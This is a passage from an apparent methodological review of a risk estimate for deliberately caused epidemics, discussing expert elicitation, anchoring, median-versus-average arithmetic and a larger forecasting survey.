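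The reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. Righetti chose experts with differing views and advised everyone to spend about five hours on the task. Some of their 90% ranges didn't overlap, so they disagreed more than their similar medians suggest. The reviewers had read a draft with his estimates and reasoning before giving their own. He acknowledges that this could have anchored them to his figures, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

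Multiplying the published figures often gives a different answer from the published result. For example, 0.15% of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750, but the published result is 2,000. One reason is that 2.5 million is an average, pulled up by a small chance of an enormous epidemic, while 2,000 is a median, the middle result of the simulations. Strictly, expected deaths are also an average, which is higher than the median when results are this lopsided.

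Even multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the product. Suppose a bakery is equally likely to have one, two or nine customers, and each customer buys the same number of loaves, which is equally likely to be one, two or nine. Both medians are 2, and their product is 4. But the nine equally likely totals are 1, 2, 2, 4, 9, 9, 18, 18 and 81, so the median number of loaves sold is 9. The averages do multiply in this example, because both are 4 and the average number of loaves sold is 16.

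Reviewers saw the overall estimate the model implied and could give a different one if they didn't trust it. Righetti then took the median for each question separately, so the median chance of an epidemic and the median expected deaths could come from different people, and no single reviewer necessarily believed both. Among the six experts, the median chance tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, but median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

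### The larger survey

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, helped run a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters in 2025. They answered without seeing Righetti's estimates, so their answers are a better check on his judgement. The survey isn't fully independent of his review, because the institute picked his five superforecasters from respondents who had given good answers.

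For laboratory work, the survey implied success rates of about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biologists, compared with the 1% and 20% that Righetti uses. Individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Respondents expected about 5% of plotters to continue for a year, fewer than the past cases suggest.

For other parameters, Righetti gave the survey less weight. Some answers about how many people would try seemed unreasonably high to him, and he suspected that respondents had misread the question. Respondents split into two camps on whether a design capable of causing an epidemic already exists, so the median would have matched hardly anyone's view. The median expert thought that only 10% of science graduates could overcome one of the practical obstacles. Righetti treated this as too low for his purposes because the question covered all such graduates, while his model applies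 the figure only to those who had already succeeded in the laboratory. These are fair reasons, but his final figures therefore depend more on his own judgement than a reader might assume from the number of respondents.

Measurements can replace some of these guesses. When Righetti wrote his report, he knew of no public study that had tested how well novices do laboratory work, but Hong and colleagues have since published one. The share of people who would try to cause an epidemic will be harder to estimate. Righetti thinks government agencies may estimate it better than other researchers because they have private information about plots.
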